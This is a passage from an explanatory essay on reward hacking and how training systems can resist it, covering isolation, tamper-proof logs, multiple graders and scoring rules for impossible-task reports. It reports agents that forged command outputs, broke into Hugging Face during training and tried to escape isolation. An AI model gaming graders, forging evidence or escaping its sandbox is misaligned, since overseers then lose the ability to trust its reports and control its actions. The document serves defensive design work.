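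Developers can apply the same principle to the whole training system. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the responsible approach at present is to train its leading models without live internet access. It runs them in restricted environments on virtual machines, behind barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to get out or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI adds that the Hugging Face break-in showed why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

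Its September guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them later. This would protect the evidence that graders and investigators use, but it wouldn't have stopped all the forgeries in the Hugging Face incident. Some agents there arranged for a command to show a false result, which unalterable storage would simply have preserved. To prevent such forgeries, the system that records a command's output must also be outside the agent's control.

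Isolation and hardening protect the scoring rule, its inputs and the channel that carries the score. They remove opportunities to cheat but don't change the agent's incentive to do so.

### Using several graders

A designer can also have several graders judge the same work. Suppose each of three graders misses 20 percent of cheats. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same cheat only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. But if 5 percent of cheats fool every grader, perhaps because all the graders are language models with similar training, and each grader independently misses 20 percent of the rest, the three together miss about 5.8 percent. Adding more graders of the same kind can't bring this below 5 percent.

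An agent in training would also learn to prefer the cheats in that 5 percent, because those earn reward. Graders that were trained differently or look at different evidence are therefore more useful than extra copies of one grader. Designers can also pick graders at random for each attempt, so that an agent can't adapt to a particular one, and run a much more expensive check on a few attempts that look clean.

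Using several graders makes the scoring rule harder to fool, which lowers the expected gain from cheating. This reduces the agent's incentive to cheat as well as its opportunity, but only for cheats that at least one grader would catch.

### Whether repairs can keep up

There is a general argument that fixing loopholes one at a time must eventually fail. Training searches for whatever earns the most reward. If a cheat earns more than honest work, or the same reward for less effort, a wide enough search will find it. Each fix removes one cheat, but more capable agents working on longer tasks have more possible actions, and developers keep increasing the amount of training. People then have to find loopholes faster than a search that keeps getting stronger does.

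At the rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 1,000 training attempts would contain about 65 successful cheats for the reward to reinforce before the repair (6.5 percent) and 8 after it (0.8 percent). But if developers then trained the model for ten times as long, there would be about 80 cheats, more than before the repair. This assumes that the rate stays constant, but reinforcement would probably raise it. Cheating in the benchmark was also rare in tasks of one or two steps and rose sharply at five, which fits the claim that longer tasks leave more room for it.

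An agent also gets a new score for every attempt, so it can learn about its grader's weaknesses without limit. But the grader improves only when someone establishes that a particular attempt was a cheat, which takes human judgement in doubtful cases.

The argument is convincing for an unlimited search, and no list of repairs can prove that no more are needed. It is much weaker as a forecast for the next few years. Many recent cheats exploited plain mistakes, such as a timer the agent could overwrite or a task with no solution. Recognising that breaking into Hugging Face was wrong took no subtle human judgement, and a language model asked to read the agents' plans could have flagged it. Cheating also does not always rise with capability. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, from UA.News, reports that the testing company Gray Swan found the lowest rate among the models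 it compared, 0.8 percent, in OpenAI's advanced GPT-6.2 Astra.

People also don't have to find every loophole themselves, because one AI system can attack a grader while another repairs it, until the attacks stop succeeding. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* investigates whether a weaker model, given more computing time for these repairs, can make a grader withstand stronger models. The defence has an advantage because it can keep a library of every cheat it has seen and test for all of them. But a grader made stricter in this way may start to reject honest work, and some cheats will remain if the attacker and the repairer both overlook them.

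Better-designed tasks can reduce the incentive to cheat, because agents tend to cheat when honest work is failing. Developers could let an agent report that a task is impossible or that its grader is broken, with evidence that someone can check. If a confirmed report earned half the full reward, an agent facing an impossible task would expect more reward from reporting it than from any cheat with less than a 50% chance of success.

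Paying for reports gives the agent a reason to complain about tasks that are merely hard. Designers could instead reward the agent for judging its own complaint accurately. The agent states a probability q that a checker will uphold the complaint, and loses

(q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the checker upholds it and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is 30 percent, an agent that says 0.3 loses 0.21 on average, while one that says 0.9 loses 0.57. Exaggeration therefore costs points. An agent could still avoid any loss by never complaining, so the designers would have to ask for the probability in some randomly chosen episodes whether or not the agent had a complaint.

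This method gives agents less reason to attack graders when a task is impossible, but it doesn't help when a task is possible but very difficult. It also makes the checker part of the scorer. An agent that can forge evidence of a missing file can collect its reward without attempting the task, so the checker has to inspect the original task files from outside the agent's environment.
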